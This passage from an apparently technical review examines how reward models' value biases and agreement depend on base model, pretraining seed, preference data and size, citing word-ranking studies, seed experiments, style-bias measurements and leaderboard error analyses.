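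The p-values are good evidence that these ten models differ, but weaker evidence about future Gemma-based reward models. Ten models can be divided into a group of four and a group of six in 210 ways, so a permutation test that reassigned whole models could not give a p-value below about 0.005. Some of the published values are below 0.001, so those tests must have counted prompts or words as separate observations. But the 54 prompts are paraphrases of two questions, and three of the four Gemma-based models come from Skywork or reuse a Skywork model's weights.

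The results for MFD2 are less consistent. On positive prompts, Llama-based models rank authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models rank care, loyalty and sanctity words higher (p < .001 for each). These differences should reverse on negative prompts, but only the one for care does. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranks the words higher as the best thing also ranks them higher as the worst thing, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a difference in values. The difference for fairness is not significant on negative prompts.

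The researchers also analyzed the token scores from the 2025 study, using only the "greatest" and "worst" prompts. Those scores cover verbs and adjectives but not words that span several tokens. They found the same trends for agency, communion, authority and sanctity.

### One developer, two base models

The ten models differ in many ways besides their base, so the most useful comparison is between GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which Ray2333 trained on the same preference data. Here are the highest scores that Christian and colleagues recorded for the "greatest thing ever" prompt, leaving out repeated spellings.

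| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |
| bliss | 3.92 | Opportunity | 2.64 |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Christian and colleagues describe the Llama-based list as more individualistic and active, and the Gemma-based list as more interdependent and emotional.

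The contrast between "freedom" and "love" is smaller than it sounds. The Llama-based model scores the two 0.11 apart, so by the Bradley–Terry formula it predicts that 53% of comparisons would favour "freedom". It also ranks "CONNECTION", "UNITY" and "loyalty" near the top. A clearer difference between the two models is that no spelling of "freedom" is among the Gemma-based model's top 20 tokens.

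This pair rules out the developer and the preference data as explanations, which the comparison of all ten models can't do. But there is only one pair, with one training run per model, and retraining alone can reorder a fair number of responses. The pair may also overstate how much a typical reward model inherits from its base model. Ray2333's method keeps the base model's word-predicting layer during training and adds a penalty that preserves the model's ability to write. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* notes that this could make the base model's tendencies last longer.

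### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, their base models should already have it. A base model gives each possible next word a probability instead of a score. The researchers gave the 54 prompts to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used the probabilities to rank the 82 Big Two nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

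On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on negative prompts (F(1, 208) = 58.3, p < .001). The pretrained versions, before instruction tuning, showed the same interaction (F = 43.2). The 208 degrees of freedom are the 216 observations (54 prompts × two models × two word categories) minus eight estimated means. The test shows that these two models differ consistently across phrasings of the question.

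The result for the pretrained versions is the most informative in this part of the study because those models had not yet been trained on preferences, so reward training did not cause the difference between them. The difference could come from the pretraining text, the architecture or the vocabulary, but the comparison doesn't separate these.

### The reward that turns one model into another

Comparing 82 nouns can reveal only the differences those nouns cover. To search the whole vocabulary, the researchers turned the difference between two language models into a reward.

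In RLHF, training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₁:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π₂/π₁) over the responses that the new model π₂ writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

so training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

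r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

with c(x) = β · log Z(x). This c(x) depends only on the prompt, like the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for training on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on the same algebra.

The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. A token gets a high reward if Llama is much more likely than Gemma to produce it.

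In practice, rare tokens spoil the ranking. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and their tiny probabilities can still differ by a factor of thousands. The researchers therefore weight each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under π₁ and q for the probability under π₂, the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) is

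MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

In the following invented example, the raw log-ratio puts a piece of program code far above "Freedom".

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log(q/p) | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Joy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| .assertFalse | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The weighting moves the code fragment's score to nearly zero and leaves "Freedom" and "Love" at the two ends. But the derivation no longer applies, because training Gemma on MWLR scores would not produce Llama. MWLR is better understood as an index of where two models' answers differ most.

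### Testing the measure on an altered model

To test whether MWLR can detect a known difference, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive prompts with one of ten words from MFD2's authority list, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The training set paired each word with 36 prompts, and the model went through these 360 examples 50 times. After training, it always answered the nine held-out prompts with one of the ten words.

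The researchers compared the original and altered models with eight candidate measures. When the prompts used the chat format from training, four of the measures put all ten planted words in their top ten. Without that format, MWLR and a version that weights only by q did best. They chose MWLR because swapping the two models only flips the sign of its scores. Among the MFD2 categories, only the authority virtues had scores different from zero.

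This was an easy test because the fine-tuning completely replaced the model's answers. It shows that MWLR detects a large change without reporting false ones, but not how well it distinguishes subtle differences from noise.

### Twenty-one comparisons

MWLR ranks "Freedom" first among the tokens shared by the vocabularies of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B when it is applied to the two models with the "greatest thing ever" prompt. "Love" is second to last, and the pair of asterisks that starts bold text in Markdown is last because the small Gemma model tends to print its answer in bold. Llama's end of the list also includes tokens that aren't about agency, such as "Friend" in sixth place and "Har" in seventh. These are presumably the starts of "Friendship" and "Harmony", since the method looks only at the first token of an answer.

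The researchers repeated this for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons. "Freedom" was among the highest-scoring tokens in 17 of them, and "Love" was in the bottom two in all 21. The gap always grew with the size of the Gemma model, and it grew with the size of the Llama model with one exception, so it is not peculiar to small models. But the 21 comparisons involve only ten models from two families, so they are closer to one comparison repeated at different sizes than to 21 separate tests.

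At least two things besides stronger values could explain the growth with size. Here are the published scores for Llama 3.2 3B against each Gemma model.

| Token | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Love | −0.39 | −0.62 | −0.64 |
| Asterisks for bold text | −0.51 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Formatting is one difference that could account for some of the change in "Love" between the 2B and 9B Gemma models. The 2B model puts some probability on starting with asterisks. The two larger models hardly ever start with them, which leaves more probability for the word itself.

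A model's confidence also affects the score. MWLR gives little weight to tokens that are rare in both models, but not to tokens that are rare in only one. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 25% of the time. If Gemma's probability for the word is 2%, the score is 0.34. If it is 0.001%, the score is 1.27. Gemma rarely answers "Freedom" in either case, yet the second score is nearly four times as high. A larger model that puts almost all its probability on one answer will therefore produce a larger gap than a smaller model, even if both have the same top answer.

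The base models and the reward models thus differ in the same direction, as expected if reward models inherit values from their base models. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how this inheritance would work, and that finding out will require tools for examining the networks' internals. The sample is also small, with only two model families, so anything else that distinguishes most Gemma-based reward models from most Llama-based ones would correlate equally well with the base models' probabilities. Testing whether the base model is responsible requires training reward models that differ only in their base.

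### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers have also looked for differences in what reward models favour without using word lists. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025), who also co-authored the word-list study, examined which people's opinions reward models reproduce. Seven public reward models scored the possible answers to 493 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US pollster, and to questions from PRISM, a set of conversations in which people from many countries rated language models. Elle converted each model's scores for a question into percentages and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close these were to the percentages of people who gave each answer.

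How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models. The models were much more alike in which groups they matched best. On the Pew questions, their rankings of demographic groups had an average pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The closest matches were with people from the American South with less formal education.

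The overall figures are hard to interpret because the percentages depend on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models for reasons other than preference. A model whose scores barely vary will produce nearly equal percentages, which may be close to the answers of any group whose members disagree with each other. This could also explain some of the consistency between models, and measuring how far each group's answers are from an even split would have shown how much.

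Elle's data do not isolate the effect of the base model, because the seven models mostly differ in base, developer and preference data at once. The closest to a controlled comparison is among OpenAssistant's three models, and its results are mixed. On PRISM, the small Pythia model (0.83) is closer to the model based on DeBERTa, an older Microsoft network (0.85), than to the large Pythia model (0.93). On BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, the results do follow the base model. Both Pythia models tended to prefer the answer "unknown", while the DeBERTa model tended to prefer the stereotyped answer.

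### Whose style reward models favour

If a reward model inherits its base model's habits, it might favour text that resembles the base model's writing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests this for five reward models. For each response, the researchers calculated how probable the text was per byte under a given language model and subtracted the median for nine other language models. A positive difference means the response is more typical of that model than of the others. They correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 responses to real users' prompts.

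The correlations are weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, though individual ones reach 0.37. They are hard to attribute to style alone, since the calculation pools all prompts and a strong language model may assign higher probability to good answers because they are good.

The choice of reward models makes this study more useful than Elle's for separating the effects of the base model from those of training. Three of the five come from Skywork's second series, which used one training procedure on different base models. A fourth, from Ai2, has the same base model as one of those three but different training. The table also includes four other tendencies that Fein and colleagues measured.

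| Measure | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the style of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with the style of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Correlation with the style of Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Correlation with the style of Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Sides with a user's wrong answer | 31% | 24% | 58% |
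| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is wordy (points) | 7.5 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| Accuracy gap between first- and last-listed answers in maths (points) | 24.3 | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and correctness | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In the style results, reward models do not simply favour the style of their own base model. All five favour the style of Qwen2.5 7B most, whatever their base, and Skywork's Qwen-based model favours Llama 3.1's style over that of its own base. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their preference data.

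Each reward model's published correlations with all ten language models form a profile that can be compared with those of other reward models, though the paper does not do this. The profiles of the two Skywork models in the table, which have different base models, correlate at 0.92, while those of the two Llama-based models, which were trained differently, correlate at only 0.54. These figures are rough because each profile has ten values, but they suggest that training shapes style preferences more than the base model does. The tendencies to side with users and to penalise wordy answers follow the same pattern.

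The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. The two Llama-based models are more alike in how the order of the options affects them on maths problems and in how well the confidence statements they prefer track correctness. So different tendencies may have different sources, and a finding about agency and communion need not apply to flattery or length. However, the comparison includes only one reward model for each combination of base and training, so any single row could be a coincidence.

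Malik and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models favour responses from language models related to their own base model. On average, reward models ranked these responses slightly higher. That average alone doesn't show whether the effect comes from the base model or the preference data, since some reward models may have trained on responses written by relatives of their base model.

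## Training experiments that vary one factor at a time

An experimenter can train two reward models that differ in only one respect and measure how far their rankings diverge. Public reward models don't allow this comparison because they differ in several respects at once. For example, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compares three public models on ten responses to each prompt. UltraRM-13B disagreed with a Skywork model built on Qwen about 10% more often than with one built on Llama. The paper attributes such disagreement to different preference datasets and annotators. But the base models also differ, and UltraRM starts from a Llama 2 model. If both Skywork models belong to the company's second series, which used the same training procedure throughout, the base model is the more likely explanation.

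The effect of a factor is the agreement between models that share it minus the agreement between models that don't. Retraining with a different random seed causes some disagreement by itself, so seeds need to vary equally in both groups.

### The random seed

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this design. In 2023, they pretrained 15 copies of T5, an older Google language model, five each with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text.

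They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, using a different seed for each, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. These form 300 pairs, of which 50 share a pretraining seed and 250 don't. Two of the tasks used preference data, one on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the other on replies from an assistant (Helpfulness). In the third task, the models learned from individually labelled examples to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source.

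Accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets barely varied. The largest TL;DR models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for any size and task. But the models often disagreed about new responses from a policy.

| Task and size | Pairs ordered alike, different pretraining seeds | Pairs ordered alike, shared pretraining seed | Same best of 16, different pretraining seeds | Same best of 16, shared pretraining seed |
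|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 81.1% | 90.4% | 44.7% | 69.5% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 78.0% | 88.6% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 80.5% | 88.5% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 81.0% | 87.4% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 81.2% | 86.0% | 43.6% | 54.7% |

Models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Tau between these models was about 0.6, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 between models that shared a pretraining seed.

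Two public reward models built on Gemma 2 27B share a pretraining run as well as Google's data and architecture, so some of their extra agreement would exist even if every base model came from the same company and used the same text and recipe. In Christian and colleagues' regression, sharing a base model is associated with a tau 0.05 higher, while sharing a pretraining seed adds 0.10 to 0.21 in this experiment. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the regression used single tokens and the experiment used whole responses. Still, separate pretraining runs could produce an effect as large as the regression's even if all the base models were trained to do the same thing.

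Models with different pretraining seeds still agree more than their accuracy implies. Two models that each order 71.4% of pairs correctly and err independently would agree on 59% of pairs, but the largest TL;DR models agreed on 78%. This comparison is rough, because accuracy was measured on labelled pairs and agreement on the policy's responses, and because human labels are noisy. But it suggests that much of the agreement comes from what all 25 models shared, such as the preference data, the kind of pretraining text and the architecture.

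In the table, the chance that models sharing a pretraining seed pick the same best-of-16 response falls as the models grow, from 69.5% to 56.7% on TL;DR and from 62.0% to 54.7% on Helpfulness. The chance changes much less among models with different pretraining seeds. The fine-tuning seed therefore mattered more in the larger models, and the advantage of a shared pretraining run shrank. Three sizes of one old architecture are too few to tell whether this continues in models of 8 or 70 billion parameters.

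Reward models that prefer different responses can still score each other's choices well above average. When a 3-billion-parameter TL;DR model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. Other models also scored that choice above average, by 1.96 points (89% as much) if they had the same pretraining seed and by 1.68 points (76%) if they had a different one.

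Agreement fell further when the researchers trained a policy against one of the reward models. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the policy and computed Spearman's correlation between the reward models' rankings of those summaries. The average correlation dropped during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same one.

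Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy's summaries becoming less like those in the preference data, so that the labels constrain the scores less. Training also often makes a policy's responses to the same prompt more alike, which may contribute to the drop because similar responses are harder to rank consistently. Having the reward models also rank summaries from different stages of training against one another would help separate the two explanations.

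*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that scores vary even among reward models that share nearly all their weights. The researchers partly trained a reward model on Gemma 2B, froze the network and trained ten separate output layers on the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. These figures don't show how often the ten models would rank responses differently, because they cover only the preferred response in each pair. A model that scored every response to a prompt two points higher than the others did would raise the variance without changing the ranking.

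### Three base models, one training procedure

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares base models that differ in more than their random seed. The researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference data and settings for both. They used Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 pairs and, from a larger collection that doesn't overlap with it, Unified Feedback, subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. They trained each reward model for two passes through its data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

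They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. They mainly measured the gap between the two models' rankings of words for agency and communion. On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, then stayed roughly constant.

Between step 1,000 and the end of training, the two models' rankings became more similar. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

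The rankings kept changing after the gap had settled. Tau between a model's ranking at step 4,000 and its final ranking was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one, so roughly 12% and 8% of token pairs switched order. The paper gives no tau for agreement between the two models.

The choice between the two datasets had little effect on the final gap, but the amount of data mattered. In these experiments, the Llama–Gemma gap largely disappeared only at about 100,000 pairs. But more pairs also meant more training steps. With 16 pairs per step and two passes over the data, the smallest subset gives about 1,600 steps and the largest about 13,000. A researcher could separate the effect of more data from that of more training by repeating the smallest subset for 13,000 steps.

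The result was different for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and on Skywork's data the gap seemed to widen during training. The gap didn't close even with the largest subset. Unified Feedback has about 850,000 pairs, so the experiment could continue with eight times as much data.

The highest-scoring tokens also remained different. The table lists the top five for each model, leaving out repeated spellings.

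| Base model | After 1,000 steps | After 9,578 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | sonder, starlight, stardust | wonder, sonder, possibility |
| Llama 3.2 3B | imagination, curiosity, unlimited, satisfying | groot, love, .SUCCESS, life, imagination |
| Qwen2.5 3B | instruction, giving, learning, information, understanding | ERCHANTABILITY, create, learning, help, creators |

"Groot" is Dutch for "large" or "great", and "ERCHANTABILITY" is part of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. After training on the same pairs, the three models had no top-five token in common. This comparison covers only five tokens out of more than 100,000, and the models may agree much better further down their lists.

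This is the best available evidence that the base model causes differences between reward models, because the preference data, loss and settings were the same. It doesn't show which part of the base model matters, and Gemma 2 2B is somewhat smaller than the other two models. The researchers fixed the random seeds, so the results don't show how much each gap would vary with different seeds. But the Llama–Gemma gap went in the same direction across datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

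The training method may have helped preserve the differences. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They set the learning rate to 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate they used to fine-tune Gemma with the same technique when checking their measure of value differences. A low rate keeps a model closer to its starting point. It may also suit some base models better than others, and those models would then learn more from the preference data despite identical settings.

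Ray2333's Gemma-based and Llama-based models still show a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but the extra penalty used in their training may be part of the reason. The researchers therefore call for more targeted experiments on this method before drawing conclusions. Training the same two base models on the same pairs, with and without the penalty, would be enough to test this.

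### Why trained policies keep their differences

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in policies. They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and two training methods (DPO and PPO).

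The policies answered questions about polite speech. In a typical one, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars, and the policy picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers fitted the answers with a model that psychologists had developed for people:

P(utterance) ∝ exp(α · (ω₁ · information + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · self-presentation))

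The three weights ω measure how much the speaker cares about conveying the true rating, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The parameter φ is the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). The parameter α determines how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

Most of the change in these parameters came in the first quarter of training. Qwen-based policies put more weight on information than Llama-based ones under both datasets and both methods, and less on self-presentation. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and training on HH-RLHF to more on kindness, but the choice of preference data mostly shifted each base model's trajectory without making the two converge. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the preference data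 or the training method.

This finding is weaker evidence about reward models than it seems, because policy training deliberately preserves the starting model. With π₁ as the starting policy and π₂ as the best policy for a given reward, the RLHF formula from the previous section gives, for two responses a and b,

log(π₂(a)/π₂(b)) = log(π₁(a)/π₁(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Suppose Llama starts out four times as likely to give the kind answer as the frank one, and Qwen equally likely to give either. A reward that favours frankness might divide both ratios by three. Llama is then 1.33 times as likely to give the kind answer as the frank one, and Qwen 0.33 times as likely, so Llama's ratio is still four times Qwen's. Two policies can therefore learn the same preferences and keep their original difference. A persistent difference between reward models is more surprising than one between policies, because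 the Bradley–Terry loss has no term that ties a reward model to its base model's word probabilities.

The PPO runs are also a limited test of the dataset's effect, because ArmoRM provided the reward for both datasets. The dataset could affect the policy only through the prompts and the earlier supervised training. ArmoRM had been trained on parts of both datasets. In these runs, φ converged to about 0.7 for all four combinations of base model and dataset, whereas under DPO it stayed higher for Qwen than for Llama. A shared reward model can therefore make policies from different base models more similar in at least one respect.

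### Forty base models and one dataset

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) varied the base model far more widely. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the HelpSteer2 data. They tried ten learning rates for each base model and kept the one that worked best on validation data. A single shared rate may suit some base models better than others, and this method avoids that problem, but the reward models then differ in learning rate as well as base.

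The best base model in each size group beat the Llama 3 model of similar size by 3% to 14% on RewardBench. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently outperformed their Llama counterparts, even though Llama 3 models were the base for half of the leaderboard's top 30 in December 2024.

They also compared reward models whose bases all came from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B but had gone through different later training.

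| Starting model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made Llama a much better starting point for reward models, mostly by improving performance on safety and difficult chat prompts. The later stages of Tulu's training reversed some of this improvement. A theoretical matrix that labels all six models "Llama 3.1" would omit these differences.

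These scores put only loose limits on agreement. The first two models in the table could agree on 57% to 89% of pairs, averaged over RewardBench's four categories, and the supervised Tulu model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 67% to 99%.

Ahrabian and colleagues could narrow this range without further training by comparing their models' answers item by item. Their 40 base models, with one dataset and one test, would provide 780 pairs, compared with 45 in Christian and colleagues' regression. The effects of base model and size would also be easier to separate than among the public models, because most families come in several sizes.

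### Changing the preference data or the size

The converse experiment keeps the base model fixed and changes the preference data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) freezes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trains a separate output layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. It then evaluates all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs.

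In the study, accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons connected to the test responses. The test labels came from a Skywork reward model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another reward model. Preference data can thus change how much a reward model agrees with a fixed reference, even when the number of pairs and the base model stay the same. The study doesn't compare the four models with one another, and because the network was frozen, the results may understate the data's effect in ordinary training.

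Different datasets may also teach reward models the same bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on two of these datasets might therefore still agree about length. The study estimates how individual training pairs affect a reward model's biases, reweights the pairs accordingly and retrains the model. The same method could test agreement directly, because it can change one tendency in the data while keeping the base model and the text of the pairs the same.

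*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the most systematic experiment on the amount of training data. The researchers labelled all the comparisons with a public 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, starting from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each small model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored the choices.

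With M comparisons, the best gain followed a curve of the form

a + b · √(log M)

This form fitted the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter models with an R² of 0.992. The researchers also derive it by arguing that a policy can't gain more than the best response in the comparisons offers. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the largest of n normally distributed values grows roughly with √(2 log n).

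The curve flattens quickly. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons, adds only about a ninth as much as the 250-fold increase before it. Similar curves fit the larger models and the runs in which random noise changed a third of the labels, though less closely. If reward models converge on each other as slowly as they approach the gold standard, differences between base models could persist even with much more data. This is a conjecture, because Aouad and colleagues don't report agreement between the small models. They have the scores to calculate it for different sizes, amounts of data and levels of noise.

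*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all built on Qwen2.5 Instruct. Accuracy rose with size, and the smaller models were influenced more by a response's style than by its overall quality. Two models of different sizes should therefore disagree most when one response is better presented but worse in substance, though the study doesn't test this.

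Skywork's second series allows a similar comparison between Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the smaller model sided with a user's wrong answer 43% of the time and the larger one 24%. When the user's answer was right, the smaller model sided with it less often (84% versus 96%). Each model was tested only on questions it could answer correctly without the user's suggestion, so the two models' questions differed. The results suggest the smaller model is less reliable in general, beyond any tendency to agree with users.

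### Factors without a clean experiment

No experiment isolates the effect of the developer. The closest comparison is between Skywork's and Ai2's reward models on Llama 3.1 8B, but those also differ in preference data. Researchers could test for a developer effect by giving several teams the same base model and preference pairs, letting each train reward models as it normally does, and checking whether models from one team agree more than models from different teams. Any effect would then have to come from the teams' code, settings and habits.

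No clean experiment has isolated the effect of benchmark performance on agreement either. Researchers can't set performance directly because it results from all the other factors, but they could change it by stopping training early or adding noise to the labels, then check whether agreement rises with accuracy.

The experiments on preference data and on size are fairly well controlled, but they measure accuracy, reward or bias instead of agreement between the trained models. Only the seed experiment measures agreement directly.

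| Factor | Experiment | Effect on agreement | What was not varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | Sharing a seed raises the share of pairs ordered alike by 5 to 11 points | Architecture, source of pretraining text, preference data |
| Fine-tuning seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | Models from the same pretraining run still order 10% to 14% of pairs oppositely | Base model, preference data |
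| Policy training | Eisenstein and colleagues | Rank correlation falls as training proceeds | The reward models |
| Base model | *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* | No tau between base models; a gap in value words largely closes for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen | Preference data, loss, settings |
| Base model | Ahrabian and colleagues | Not measured; differences in accuracy imply some disagreement | Preference data |
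| Source of preference data | *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* | Agreement with one reference model changes; agreement among the trained models not measured | Base model, number of pairs |
| Amount of preference data | Aouad and colleagues | Not measured; reward under the gold model rises ever more slowly | Base model within each series, source of labels |
| Size | *Nemotron-Cascade* | Not measured; larger models are more accurate and less swayed by style | Model family |
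| Developer | None | Unknown | |
| Benchmark performance | None | Unknown | |

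## Shared errors in larger populations of language models

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answer the same questions, which is enough data to separate factors that overlap among ten reward models. Reward models are built from similar language models, so whatever causes two language models to make similar errors could also cause two reward models to agree. However, most of the leaderboard questions come from exams with an answer key, while reward models often rank responses to prompts that have no single correct answer.

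### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues analysed three sets of answers. In the first, from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options. In the second, from the Stanford leaderboard Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand themselves.

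When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would match 12.7% and 33% of the time, respectively. All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than chance.

A résumé rating has no wrong options, so the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. This figure probably overstates the models' shared error, because both differences contain the same human rating, including any mistake in it. If the human and the two models all made unrelated errors of equal size, the two differences would still correlate at 0.5.

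Some models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers know of no public connection between the two. Models with different company labels can thus be closely related, as with the QRM reward model, which was built on Skywork's weights.

### Company, architecture and size

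The 349 models form 60,726 pairs. Kim and colleagues regressed each pair's agreement, measured in three ways, on the models' characteristics. The table gives the main results. Its last three rows combine the coefficients for the two models' accuracies with the coefficient for the product of those accuracies.

| Characteristic of the pair | Both models wrong | At least one wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
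| Same company | +0.066 | +0.079 | +0.053 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Size difference larger by one standard deviation | −0.022 | −0.023 | −0.018 |
| Both accuracies one standard deviation above average | +0.050 | +0.022 | +0.071 |
| One accuracy above average, one below | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.023 |
| Both accuracies one standard deviation below average | −0.004 | +0.023 | −0.026 |
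| R² | .34 | .30 | .45 |

Sharing an architecture raises the rate of matching mistakes by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a company raises it by 6.6. Models of different sizes make matching mistakes modestly less often (the size coefficient is −0.0215). About two thirds of the variation in matching mistakes remains unexplained.

"Architecture" here is the name of the software class that runs the model, which only roughly indicates the base model. The Llama class also covers Falcon3, Yi and a DeepSeek model, whose developers pretrained them separately, and some models derived from Microsoft's Phi-3 are labelled as Mistral. Such mismatches usually shrink a coefficient, so the effect of sharing a base model may be larger than 0.076. Part of the company effect, however, may come from shared weights, because many of the "companies" are individuals who publish several variants of one model.

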